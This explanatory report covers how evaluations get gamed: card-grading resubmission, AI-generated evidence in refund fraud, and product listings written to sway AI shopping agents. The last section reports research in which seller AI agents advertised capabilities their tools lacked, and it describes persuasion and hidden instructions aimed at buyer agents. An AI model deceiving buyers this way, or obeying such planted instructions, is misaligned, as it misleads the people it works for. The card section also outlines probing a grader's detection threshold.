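Sellers can also choose the grader. Sports Illustrated's *Comparison* gives three-month average prices for the Griffey card of $2,414 with a 10 from PSA, $1,722 with a 10 from SGC, and $691 with a 9.5 from Beckett. SGC and Beckett now belong to Collectors, PSA's parent company. For another card, the article suggests buying copies that Beckett has graded 9.5 and sending them to PSA in the hope of a 10. A seller who does this profits from differences between graders, even if neither has made a mistake.

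### Sending the same card again

The owner of a card graded 9 can break open the case and submit the card again. MLB Daily Dingers' *PSA Grading baseball cards* (2025) cites several resubmitted cards that got higher grades, with photographs and submission labels. People are more likely to publicize successes than failures, so these cases can't show how often resubmission works.

Resubmitting a card for grading can be profitable even if it usually fails. Suppose each try costs $80 and has a 20% chance of getting a 10, which would add $700 to the card's price. The average gain per try is 0.2 × $700 − $80 = $60. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An owner who stops after the first success, or after three tries, makes about $146 on average.

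The fee is realistic. Sports Illustrated's *What Kind of Cards You Should Be Grading* reports that PSA suspended its cheaper services in June 2026, which left a $79.99 service as the cheapest. Raising the fee discourages resubmission, and in this example a fee of $140 would eliminate the gain. But a higher fee also makes honest customers pay more to have a card graded once.

A failed try should also make the owner less optimistic. Suppose half of all cards graded 9 are borderline, with a 40% chance of a 10 on each try, and the other half have no chance. The average chance on the first try is still 20%. After one failure, it falls to 15%, and another try gains only $25 on average. After two failures, it is below 11%, and a third try loses about $6 on average, so a sensible owner stops. Under these assumptions, three tries would produce a 10 only 39% of the time.

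The card might also come back with a lower grade. If the card in the simpler example had a 10% chance of getting an 8, which would reduce its price by $150, the owner would lose $15 per try on average, and the gain per try would fall from $60 to $45. The gain disappears if the average loss reaches $60. When a 9 is already worth much less than a 10, a lower grade often costs the owner little.

The owner of a 10, by contrast, can lose money from a review. In *PSA downgrades Wilt Chamberlain rookie, $800k loss in new grade*, Rovell reports on a basketball card that sold for $976,000 as a 10. The buyer doubted the grade and asked for a review, and PSA lowered it to 9. The last copy graded 9 to sell at public auction had fetched $132,000. PSA paid the buyer some compensation under its grade guarantee.

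Owners therefore have a reason to challenge grades that are too low and leave alone those that are too high. Suppose 1,000 cards deserve a 9, but graders give such cards a 10 one time in five. If every owner submits once, 200 cards get a 10. If owners try up to three times and stop at a 10, 488 end up with one, even though the graders are just as accurate on each try.

Resubmitting cards distorts the counts that grading companies publish of how many copies have each grade. If nobody removes the old entries, a card that gets a 9 twice and then a 10 could appear three times, so 9s may be rarer than they seem.

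### Repeatable and noisy graders

With a perfectly repeatable grader, resubmitting a card in the hope of a higher score would cost $80 and change nothing. AGS claims this consistency and says that regrades rarely change its results. But a repeatable grader can still be inaccurate. If it wrongly gives a card a 9, it will do so every time, and the owner can't correct the mistake by resubmitting the card.

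Repeatability also makes the threshold easier to find. With a noisy grader, a seller who polishes a card and gets a better grade can't tell whether the polishing or the grader's inconsistency raised it. With a repeatable grader, any change in the grade must come from a change in the card.

Suppose a seller can apply a treatment to similar cards at 64 different strengths, and the grader detects it only above a certain strength. The seller could find that limit in six submissions by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, because 2⁶ = 64. At $80 each, the submissions would cost $480. If the grader is wrong 20% of the time, the chance that all six results are right is 26%. Testing each strength five times and taking the majority result raises this to 70%, but takes 30 submissions and costs $2,400.

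Detailed feedback makes the search even easier. A TAG customer whose card scores 947 can learn that it missed a 10 by three points and see pictures of the defects. PSA has begun telling customers of its more expensive services which defects prevented a 10, with notes such as "Centering: Back, Top-to-Bottom". An honest owner can use this feedback to decide that resubmitting a card is pointless, but someone who trims cards can also use it to decide where to cut.

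Adding noise to grades hides a threshold, but the resulting mistakes also hurt honest sellers. It is better to grade consistently and recognize resubmitted cards.

### Recognizing a card that returns

In April 2021, PSA bought Genamint, a company whose software can identify an individual card. *PSA adds Genamint to help automate grading, clear backlog* (BlowoutBuzz, 2021) reports that PSA planned to use this "card fingerprinting" to track resubmissions and changes in condition. Copies of the same card differ slightly in printing, cutting and wear, so a detailed photograph can identify one copy, much as a factory photograph identifies a printed code.

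When a card arrives, the software can compare its photograph with those already on file. If it finds a match and the card looks the same as before, the company can keep the old grade, so resubmitting the card can't earn it a higher one, even if the company's graders are inconsistent. If a corner has become sharper or the card narrower, somebody has probably altered it, because these changes don't happen on their own. The comparison could also catch a card that started slightly wide and was trimmed to a width that is normal for its type.

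Fingerprinting can't reveal an alteration made before the card was first photographed. By May 2026, PSA had been photographing every card for only about four years, so it may have no detailed picture of a card it graded earlier. A seller can also take a card to a company with separate records. Brands owned by Collectors handled roughly 80% of the market in 2025 and share information about new kinds of fraud, but competitors such as CGC and TAG graded millions of cards.

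The company also has to act on a match. MLB Daily Dingers describes resubmissions that came to light four years after PSA bought Genamint, so owning the technology evidently didn't end the practice. PSA earns a fee each time a card returns, which weakens its incentive to stop resubmissions, although inconsistent grades could damage its reputation. TAG also advertises resubmission detection, but mainly as a way to keep its published counts accurate.

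A grading company that always kept an item's original grade could never correct a mistake in it. It could instead allow one review by different graders and then record a final grade. Owners could challenge an error, but they couldn't keep resubmitting the item until they got the grade they wanted.

### Used phones and cars

*PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that inspect used phones from sellers' uploads, has separate reference answers for a phone's appearance and for other details. The appearance answers record which views of the phone are present, where the defects are and how severe they are. The other answers include the model, storage capacity, warning signs and any reason to refuse a quote. Used phones need both kinds of assessment because a phone might look perfect but have a fault that rules out an offer.

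Checking which views are present matters because a seller can most easily hide a cracked back by leaving it out of the photographs. Recognizing a resubmitted phone should be easier than recognizing a resubmitted card, because each phone has an identification number called an IMEI. *PhoneValue-Bench* keeps only the last four digits, but a marketplace that stores the whole number could detect when someone submits the same phone again with better photographs.

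Drive-through scanners photograph a used car's bodywork, tyres and underside, and models mark dents, scratches and wear. Long before these scanners existed, sellers wound back odometers to make cars seem less used. This is the best-known way to cheat on a car's condition, and it is illegal in the United States.

Replacing a car's rusted panel or a phone's back panel improves the item, unlike trimming a card. Filling a car's rust and painting over it is gaming, but it may look the same as a replaced panel in a photograph.

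## Photographs as evidence when images can be generated

Marketplaces also rely on photographs after a sale. A buyer who complains that a parcel arrived broken usually sends a picture of the damage, and the platform uses it to decide who keeps the money. The platform is then judging the buyer, and the seller loses money if it accepts a false claim. This process assumes that a photograph shows something that was really in front of a camera, and image generators have made that assumption much less safe.

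### How platforms approve refunds

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud in China. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, with one person in both groups.

When a customer asks for a refund in the platform's chat, software monitors the conversation, and certain keywords cause the platform to step in, often to approve the claim. An after-sales worker for Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, said that claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) in which the buyer keeps the item are nearly always approved right away. More expensive goods and accounts with many past refunds get stricter checks.

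Under a refund-only policy, buyers get their money back without returning the item. This saves postage on goods that are cheap or will rot on the way. All 14 platforms that Zhang and colleagues compared, including Amazon, eBay and Temu, allow it in some cases. Five publish or use a price criterion, while three Chinese platforms base the decision on the customer's record.

Approving small claims without review can be sensible. If a human review costs 5 yuan and is always right, reviewing 1,000 claims of 20 yuan each costs 5,000 yuan, so it pays for itself only if more than 250 of the claims are fake. The platform has even less reason to review claims when somebody else bears the loss. In China that is usually the merchant, who can't opt out of the policy.

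### When a fake cost more than the refund

A photograph is a useful test of a claim if it is easy for an honest claimant to produce and hard for a dishonest one. Suppose a convincing edit used to take an hour of skilled work, worth 50 yuan. Nobody would do that for a single 20-yuan refund, but four such refunds from the same picture would bring in 80 yuan. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues about a buyer who had used a manipulated photograph against four shops at once. Merchants can catch this kind of reuse by comparing pictures or searching the web for earlier copies.

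Suppose a generated picture costs 0.1 yuan. Even if only one in ten gets a 20-yuan refund, the buyer receives 2 yuan per picture on average. Lowering the price limit for automatic approval doesn't help, because the limit would have to fall almost to zero before faking stopped being worthwhile. Each picture can also be new, so searching for earlier copies finds nothing. One merchant called the buyer's position a bet with no stake, since a buyer whose claim fails still has the item.

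In *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, the *Workers' Daily* reporter 肖 (2026) describes a clothing seller who agreed to refund a buyer if the buyer cut up the unwanted garment instead of posting it back. Cutting it up would have made a false claim pointless, because the buyer couldn't have kept both the money and the clothes. The buyer sent a picture as proof, but the cut edge was a neat zigzag and the garment's bow and pattern had disappeared. When the seller pointed out these flaws, the buyer dropped the claim, then filed it again the next day, and the platform paid the refund.

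肖 also reports that a court in Hengshan, Hunan province, convicted a man who had faked pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He obtained more than 100 refunds, worth over 16,000 yuan in total, and resold the fruit. The refunds averaged roughly 160 yuan each, well above the limit that the Taobao worker described, so automatic approval of tiny claims is only part of the problem. Image generators may not matter much for tiny claims, since one fruit merchant said that a one-sentence complaint without a picture is often enough.

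### Where fabricated evidence enters

Zhang and colleagues found openings for abuse at four stages of a transaction. Before the order ships, groups that run many accounts can use AI to invent customer histories that look human. This would undermine any platform that relies on a buyer's record, although the paper supports this claim with no participant's report.

Most of the examples come from disputes. Participants had seen generated images of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and a phone case snapped in half. Some buyers also forged chat records in which the merchant appeared to agree to a refund.

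Buyers can also cheat when they have to return the item, because platforms sometimes accept the picture and refund them before the parcel reaches the merchant. A buyer can then keep both the goods and the money by sending back a counterfeit or asking the courier to turn the parcel round. If the merchant discovers this after the platform has closed the case, the money is very hard to recover.

The last place a buyer can use a fabricated picture is in conversation with the merchant, where buyers threaten to post it with a bad review unless the merchant pays. The threat can work even if the merchant knows the picture is fake, because a bad review lowers the shop's rating and its place in search results. One merchant said a bad review costs more than several lost sales.

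### Why merchants' checks fall short

Merchants' best defence is still their knowledge of their goods. One merchant rejected a picture of a detached zipper because the part was embedded in the garment and couldn't have fallen off a new one. Others ask colleagues or post suspicious pictures in merchants' chat groups. But these methods work only on fakes with visible mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which people averaged about 61% accuracy at telling generated images from real ones, compared with 50% for guessing, and generators have improved since then.

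Technical checks also have gaps. One merchant's tool mainly looked for the watermarks that some generators add, so it missed pictures with the watermark removed. Merchants and platform workers also look at metadata, the record of device and time stored with an image. A lawyer 肖 interviewed says that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy that record.

The merchant also needs evidence of the item's condition. China Daily (2025) describes a citrus seller in Zhejiang province who filmed every package before sending it, recording the fruit's colour and size and the package's serial number. Buyers sent pictures of rotten or infested fruit, and one picture had a trace of a watermark in the corner. The platform rejected the seller's complaint for lack of evidence. Packing videos can't fully settle such a dispute, because the fruit might have gone bad on the way.

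Even merchants who can prove fraud may lose money doing so. The fruit merchant in the interviews made about one yuan of profit per order, and 12 of the 17 merchants complained that proof cost them far more than it cost buyers. The citrus seller lost less than 1,000 yuan, too little for a criminal fraud case. In another China Daily case, a toy seller recovered the money for a 50-yuan plush toy only after the story spread on social media.

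### How often it happens

Zhang and colleagues chose participants who had encountered refund fraud, so their interviews help explain how it works but can't show how common generated evidence is among all claims. Participants would have missed the most convincing fakes and may have suspected some genuine pictures. The researchers did not interview fraudsters or measure real claims, and they warn that their findings may not apply to Western platforms with different policies.

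Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told China Daily in December 2025 that this kind of fraud was still rare. Forter, a company that sells fraud detection, estimated that the use of doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% in about a year, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Trading Card Sellers Warn Of Rising AI-Driven Refund Scam*. Without a starting level, the estimate doesn't show how common such claims are. A 15% rise could be from 1% of claims to 1.15%, or from 20% to 23%.

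### An Airbnb host's damage claim

A supplier can also submit doubtful pictures. Thubron's *Airbnb guest says host used AI-generated images in false $9,000 damages claim* describes one case, based on the *Guardian*'s reporting. In 2025, a London woman left a rented Manhattan apartment early because she felt unsafe in the area. The host then claimed she had caused more than £12,000 of damage. Airbnb reviewed the host's photographs and told the guest to pay £5,314.

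The guest appealed, pointing out that a crack in a coffee table looked different in two of the pictures. She also offered a witness to the apartment's condition when she left, as PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025) reports. Airbnb accepted her appeal five days after the *Guardian* questioned the company about the case. It eventually refunded the full £4,269 cost of her stay and removed the host's negative review of her.

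Airbnb told the host that it couldn't verify his images and warned him about breaking its terms. It did not go as far as finding that he had altered them, although Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* treats his use of AI as a fact. The mismatch between the two cracks, which Airbnb could have seen at its first review, is strong evidence that something was wrong with the pictures, whatever tool produced them.

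The guest was fortunate that the host sent two inconsistent pictures of the same table. If the host had sent only one, she would have needed her own evidence. Which? notes that most people photograph a hire car at pick-up and drop-off, and suggests doing the same for a holiday rental.

### Buyers and sellers on eBay and Vinted

In January 2026, several trading-card sellers on eBay accused the same buyer of inventing damage. One picture showed a graded card whose plastic case had supposedly shattered in the post. Another seller compared the buyer's picture with the card and found that the serial number and the player's blue socks were missing from the picture. Value Added Resource points out that the buyer apparently messaged the sellers for a refund without opening a formal claim. At least one seller refunded the buyer immediately.

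There is less evidence about buyers on Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand clothes. Benchmark.pl's *Oszukują na Vinted z pomocą AI. Platforma radzi, co powinni zrobić sprzedający* (2026) reports on a dispute between a buyer and a seller that allegedly involved AI. Kirkilaitė's *Įspėja apie naują sukčiavimo riziką „Vinted“ platformoje* gives a similar warning based on a story from social media. A machine-written summary, OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms*, also lists false damage claims on Amazon and the French retailer Fnac. These sources make it likely that the tactic has reached Vinted, but they don't show how widespread it is.

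It is better documented that some Vinted sellers use generated pictures to make cheap new clothes look like attractive second-hand ones. Science Feedback's *What you see is (not) what you get* identified 16 such accounts, 15 of which gave a location in France. In some supposed mirror selfies, the Apple logo on the phone faced the wrong way for a reflection. Shein and Temu sold similar clothes, and the Vinted sellers charged from almost double to about five times as much. Buyers complained about the fabric and fit, and some said the labels were missing.

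The investigators found the accounts by scrolling through Vinted's recommendations, which began to show more like them after they had viewed a few. So the 16 accounts they found can't be used to estimate how many accounts do this. But the way the recommendations changed does suggest that the system gave the pictures more exposure, or at least didn't limit it.

Vinted's rules require sellers to take their own photographs, but Science Feedback found no option for reporting a generated image. Its investigators reported several listings as inaccurate. Vinted hid one, then restored it, and the item sold. Another sold two days after the report.

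Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, now requires sellers to include at least one unretouched photograph of the item, according to *Trop de produits embellis par l'IA ?* (Grumiaux, 2026). Sellers may still use generated images under certain conditions. Honest sellers can comply easily, since anyone who has the item can photograph it. Enforcement is harder, because Etsy still has to recognize a generated picture that a seller presents as real. An unretouched photograph also doesn't prove who made the item, and *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) reports that goods falsely labelled "handmade" were eroding shoppers' confidence long before AI listings arrived.

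### What the remedies cost an honest claimant

Image detectors create no extra work for honest claimants unless they wrongly flag a picture. Suppose 50 of 1,000 damage claims are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real pictures. It flags 45 fraudulent claims and about 48 honest ones. If the platform refuses every flagged claim, more than half of the people it refuses are honest. If it only asks for more evidence when a claim is flagged, the same 48 people lose some time. Some platform workers in the Chinese study already check flags by hand before they contact a customer.

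If asked for photographs from several angles or a video, an honest buyer who still has the broken item can provide them in a few minutes. A buyer who has thrown it away may be unable to, and nobody can film the opening of a parcel that is already open. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that most customers refuse to provide live unboxing videos, so a refusal is weak evidence of fraud.

Participants also said that fraudsters usually can't produce consistent extra pictures, but this advantage is shrinking. In November 2025, a buyer in China used a fake video to claim that six out of eight crabs had arrived dead. The seller paid 195 yuan, then counted the crabs and found that the numbers of males and females differed between the buyer's photographs and video. Police detained the buyer for eight days. In China Daily, Zhao recommended demanding longer videos with several specific actions,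 because AI at the time struggled to keep such footage smooth. Better generators will weaken that test, and Zhang and colleagues note that some fraudsters can already feed prepared video into a phone in place of the live camera.

With signed capture, the device would attach a cryptographic signature to the picture as it is taken. The signature is a code computed from the image and a secret key, and any later change to the image makes the signature invalid. Ordinary metadata has no such protection. An honest claimant with a suitable phone would hardly notice the process, but one with an older phone might be unable to comply. The platform would also have to check the signature before compressing the picture, because compression changes the image. Even a valid signature wouldn't prove that the camera was pointing at the item the merchant sent, rather than at a screen or somebody else's broken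 item.

A mark built into the product or its packaging helps with that last problem. Zhang and colleagues propose random patterns or unique codes, linked to a QR code for each shipment. The buyer only has to include the mark in the picture, unless the damage has destroyed it or the packaging has been thrown away. The merchant pays for the marking, which is hard to justify on an order that earns one yuan. Marks would stop a buyer from using one picture against four shops. They are less effective against a buyer who has the real item and can add fake damage to a picture of it, leaving the genuine mark visible. The missing serial number on the eBay card exposed the edit, but a more careful edit would have kept the number.

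A physical return gives the seller the item itself, which is why eBay card sellers advise one another to insist on it. Return postage is a greater burden on cheaper items. An honest buyer who spends 12 yuan on postage to recover 20 yuan keeps only 8, while the same postage matters little for a 500-yuan jacket. The platform could repay the postage when an inspection confirms the damage, so the honest buyer would lose only time. The return also has to come before the refund, or the buyer can send back something else. Returns can't help with rotten fruit or a coffee table in Manhattan.

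No single remedy suits both a bag of oranges and a graded baseball card, so a platform has to decide which claimants to ask for more evidence. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, suggests in 肖's report that software should handle small, ordinary claims first. People would review large orders, frequent refunds and claims from new accounts, using packing videos, original pictures and delivery records. This would spare most honest buyers any extra work, but an honest first-time customer would wait longer than a regular one for the same refund.

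## Product listings written for AI shopping agents

A buyer may let a shopping agent choose which product to buy. The agent has to compare listings from sellers who each want it to choose theirs.

### How an agent's choice works as a grade

Some agents use a screenshot of the results page, and others receive the same listings from the marketplace as structured text. A language model reads the listings and the buyer's request, weighs the prices, ratings, badges and descriptions, and picks a product to recommend or buy.

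A shopping agent's choice of product acts as a grade because it decides which seller gets paid, but there is no fixed threshold for passing. An authenticity grader can pass every genuine bag, while an agent buying one tube of toothpaste rejects all the others on the page, however good they are. A listing's success therefore depends on the other listings, and any share of sales one seller gains comes from the rest.

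Economists often describe such choices with a logit model. Each listing *j* has a utility *U*ⱼ, which combines its price, rating, position and other features, and the agent picks it with probability

exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum covers every listing on the page. Adding 0.5 to one listing's utility multiplies its odds by about 1.65, so a listing with a 10% chance would rise to about 15%.

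### What the 2025 agents picked

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated these utilities with a mock online store. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they copied eight listings from Amazon and showed them in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person, and then had to put one item in the cart.

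The researchers made 500 versions of each category's page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because they assigned badges at random, hidden differences in product quality couldn't explain a badge's effect. They tested three models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The table takes a product that an agent picks 10% of the time and shows what would happen if one thing about it changed. The last row comes from applying the logit formula to the published estimates.

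| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |

All three models picked more often from the top row, but they favored different columns. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. Without any position effect, it would pick each product 12.5% of the time.

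Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The position effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a text list, so it doesn't come from how the models process images. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release, so a seller who has learned how one model behaves may have to start again after an update.

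The agents also made some obvious mistakes. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a lower-rated product in 28.7% of trials. Agents in real stores may do better, since they can open product pages and ask the buyer questions, which the mock store didn't allow.

### One rewritten description

The platform controls a listing's position and badges, so Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting the description, which the seller does control.

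The researchers first ran 200 trials per category with the original listings, changing only the positions, and recorded how often the agent bought each product. They then chose one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave a second model, acting for the product's seller, the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. They told it to make the description more appealing to the agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then put in the new description and repeated the same 200 trials.

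On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages hide a very uneven result. In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the change was not statistically significant. The other six were large:

| Buyer | Product | Gain in market share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | iPhone cover | 9.0 |
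| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Office lamp | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Toothpaste | 9.0 |

A one-in-four chance of such a gain is attractive when a rewrite costs almost nothing. A seller with access to the same model could also test several versions and publish only the best. But only one seller rewrote a description in each test. If all eight did, their gains and losses would add up to zero.

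### Clearer descriptions and persuasion

Rewriting a listing can help by adding a true fact relevant to the buyer's choice or making one easier to find. If a buyer wants a dimmable lamp and the listing for one doesn't mention its dimmer, adding that detail helps the shopping agent choose a suitable lamp, even though the lamp itself is no better.

Persuasion aimed at an AI shopping agent changes which product it chooses without giving the buyer any more relevant information. Hidden instructions are an attack on the agent rather than a description of the product, because they try to make the agent obey the seller instead of comparing products.

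Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a sentence in a product description sways a model's choice. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. They call the price increase at that point the sentence's price-equivalent. The two products appeared first equally often and had the added sentence equally often.

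The table gives some results for headphones. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
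| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With GPT-4o as the buyer, the best-seller sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. If the claim is true, some of that premium may be reasonable, because sales figures can tell a buyer something about quality. The last row is a clearer case of persuasion, because both descriptions state the same fact. GPT-4o would accept a price 22% higher for the more positive wording than for the competing product's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

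Win rates at equal prices can overstate how much a sentence in a product listing is worth. When prices were equal, GPT-4o picked the product listed as low in stock in 95% of trials, but a 1.6% higher price cancelled the effect. The premium that cancels a sentence's effect can also be small because the model is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet usually picked the expert-recommended headphones at equal prices, even though the recommendation was worth only a 1.6% price difference.

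Wording affects a shopping agent's choices even when the facts stay the same. Buecheler and colleagues had a model write twelve truthful versions of one description, all making the same claims about popularity and stock. Their effects were equivalent to price changes of 2.3% to 8.0%, although the test covered only one pair of products. A seller can therefore obey a rule against inventing features and still gain by searching for the phrasing a model responds to.

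A seller can write a false claim in a listing as easily as a true one. If an agent rewards claims without verifying them, a seller with a poor product can benefit from the same claims as a seller with a good one.

### Newer agents and competing sellers

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as buyers in a market where many sellers rewrite their listings at once. The products were data tools, programs that fetch information from Amazon or Instagram, rather than consumer goods. This gave the researchers ground truth, because they could run every tool and record which questions it answered.

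Ten tools competed on each platform. Each tool had a seller agent that saw the tool's real output, every competing description and the number of times buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. The seller agent's only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. The buyer agents picked a tool for each of 360 questions, such as what a product's bestseller rank was, using only the tools' descriptions, which could be up to 300 characters long.

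The researchers tested five models as sellers. With all five, the tool descriptions advertised more kinds of data over time, including some that the tool failed to return for more than half of the products or accounts tested. With four of them, buyers still mostly picked capable tools and answered as many questions as before.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. Its final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list. The share of questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where picking a tool at random would have achieved 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

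This is close to Akerlof's problem, because a good tool has no way to stand out once every tool claims to do everything. The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. The experiment left out reviews, sales and sellers' names to isolate the effect of the descriptions. Real marketplaces show this information, which would probably soften the collapse.

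A decisive fact in a listing can protect a buyer if it is true. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) includes data on how models select tools. In one test, a small OpenAI model picked the first of two identical tools 72 percentage points more often than the second. The gap disappeared when a stated limit determined which tool could do the job. In another test with five tools, GPT-5.4-mini, o4-mini and a DeepSeek model always picked the one with the most sales talk, wherever it appeared. Claude picked it 47% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

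### Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT

These experiments show that sellers could gain by writing for agents. To find out whether real listings had changed, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, compared samples of Etsy listings from before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They drew the samples from about 1.06 million listings created before the release and about 5 million created afterwards.

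They measured machine-usable information, which is how much a listing's text helps a model predict an agent's decision about it. The agent here was GPT-5-mini, a stand-in for ChatGPT, which read each title and description and answered either "select" or "pass". The researchers then trained two copies of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict those answers. One copy read the listing and the other had to guess without it. For a listing *x* and a decision *y*, the information in bits is

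log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*),

where *g*′[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the first copy gave to the actual decision and *g*[∅](*y*) is the probability that the second copy gave to it. The average over many listings gives the machine-usable information for that period.

The researchers kept equal numbers of selected and rejected listings, so the copy without the text could do no better than 50% accuracy. If reading a listing raises the probability of the correct answer to 80%, the listing contains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. A listing that makes the answer certain contains one bit, and one that misleads the model scores below zero.

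Listings from before ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits, and those from afterwards averaged 0.788. This rise of 0.143 bits is about 40% of the maximum possible rise of 0.355. It is equivalent to the model's typical confidence in the correct answer rising from about 78% to 86%.

The score measures how easily the agent's decisions can be predicted from the text, not how often the agent selects a listing. An obviously bad listing therefore scores as high as an obviously good one. The word "scarce" tended to raise the score, but so did "junk", which made rejection more predictable. Many cheerful words lowered it.

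#### Other explanations

To check whether the rise came from a general change in writing or a flaw in the method, Frey and Ethayarajh repeated the analysis on US drug labels as a placebo test. Manufacturers have little freedom to adapt these labels because the wording follows official templates. The labels showed no detectable change.

Sellers might also have used AI to polish their prose without thinking about AI buyers. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5-mini reword listings from before ChatGPT while keeping all the facts. The score rose by only 0.019 bits. A commercial detector also classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. These results make rewording an unlikely explanation, but because the test held the facts constant, it doesn't rule out that sellers who ask a chatbot for help may end up including more facts.

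The median description grew from 123 to 245 words, but the rise was still 0.117 bits after the researchers accounted for length, price, ratings, reviews and discounts. It was above average for electronics and close to zero for art and collectibles, where buyers may object to signs of AI.

If descriptions had become better for everyone, people's decisions should have become more predictable too. Frey and Ethayarajh asked people recruited online to decide on older and newer listings, then estimate the chance that another reader of the listing would guess their choice. Newer listings showed no clear change in human-usable information (−0.015 bits, 95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). The comparison is imperfect because people judged their own predictability, while the machine measure came from a trained model's predictions.

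#### The link with sales

Etsy's data didn't include sales, so the researchers used review counts as a rough substitute. Among newer listings that the agent would select, each additional bit was associated with 81.9% more reviews. This fell to 15.5% when they compared listings from the same seller and adjusted for age. The average rise was only 0.143 bits, which would correspond to about 2% more reviews at the lower rate. Among older listings that the agent would select, each additional bit was associated with 25.2% fewer reviews.

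The reversal fits the idea that writing for machines began to increase sales once people used them to shop. But strong sales may also lead sellers to put more effort into describing a product.

#### Why the data can't show intent

The listings show what sellers wrote and when they created each page, but not why. One seller may have tested descriptions on ChatGPT, another may have copied a successful competitor or used one of Etsy's own AI features, and a third may have added more detail for human buyers. All three could end up with the same text. Frey and Ethayarajh therefore define a "mecha-nudge" by its effects, as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making things materially worse for people.

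The timing doesn't settle the question either. Compared with the summer of 2022, the score was 0.110 bits higher in the first half of 2023, 0.054 higher a year later and 0.120 higher in the first half of 2025. The second rise fits the October 2024 launch of ChatGPT Search, which could read live listings. The first is harder to explain as an attempt to win over AI shoppers, because ChatGPT then based its recommendations on old training data. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have tried anyway and eased off when they saw no reward, but something else might have changed in 2023.

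A marketplace such as Etsy could get better evidence by telling a random group of sellers how many of their visitors come from AI agents, then checking whether those sellers edit their listings more than others do.

### Simulated markets

Simulations let researchers observe every seller's choices, but the results depend on the rules the researchers build in. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which the platform adapts as well as the sellers. Six sellers chose how heavily to manipulate their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The platform chose how much those bids counted in its ranking and which products got badges. The sellers and the platform learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating.

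The buyer in this simulation was a formula with fixed biases, not a language model. Affonso based the formula's position effects partly on the experiments by Allouah and colleagues and made them much larger than the effects of quality and price. The outcome was the consumer's surplus, meaning the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
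| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

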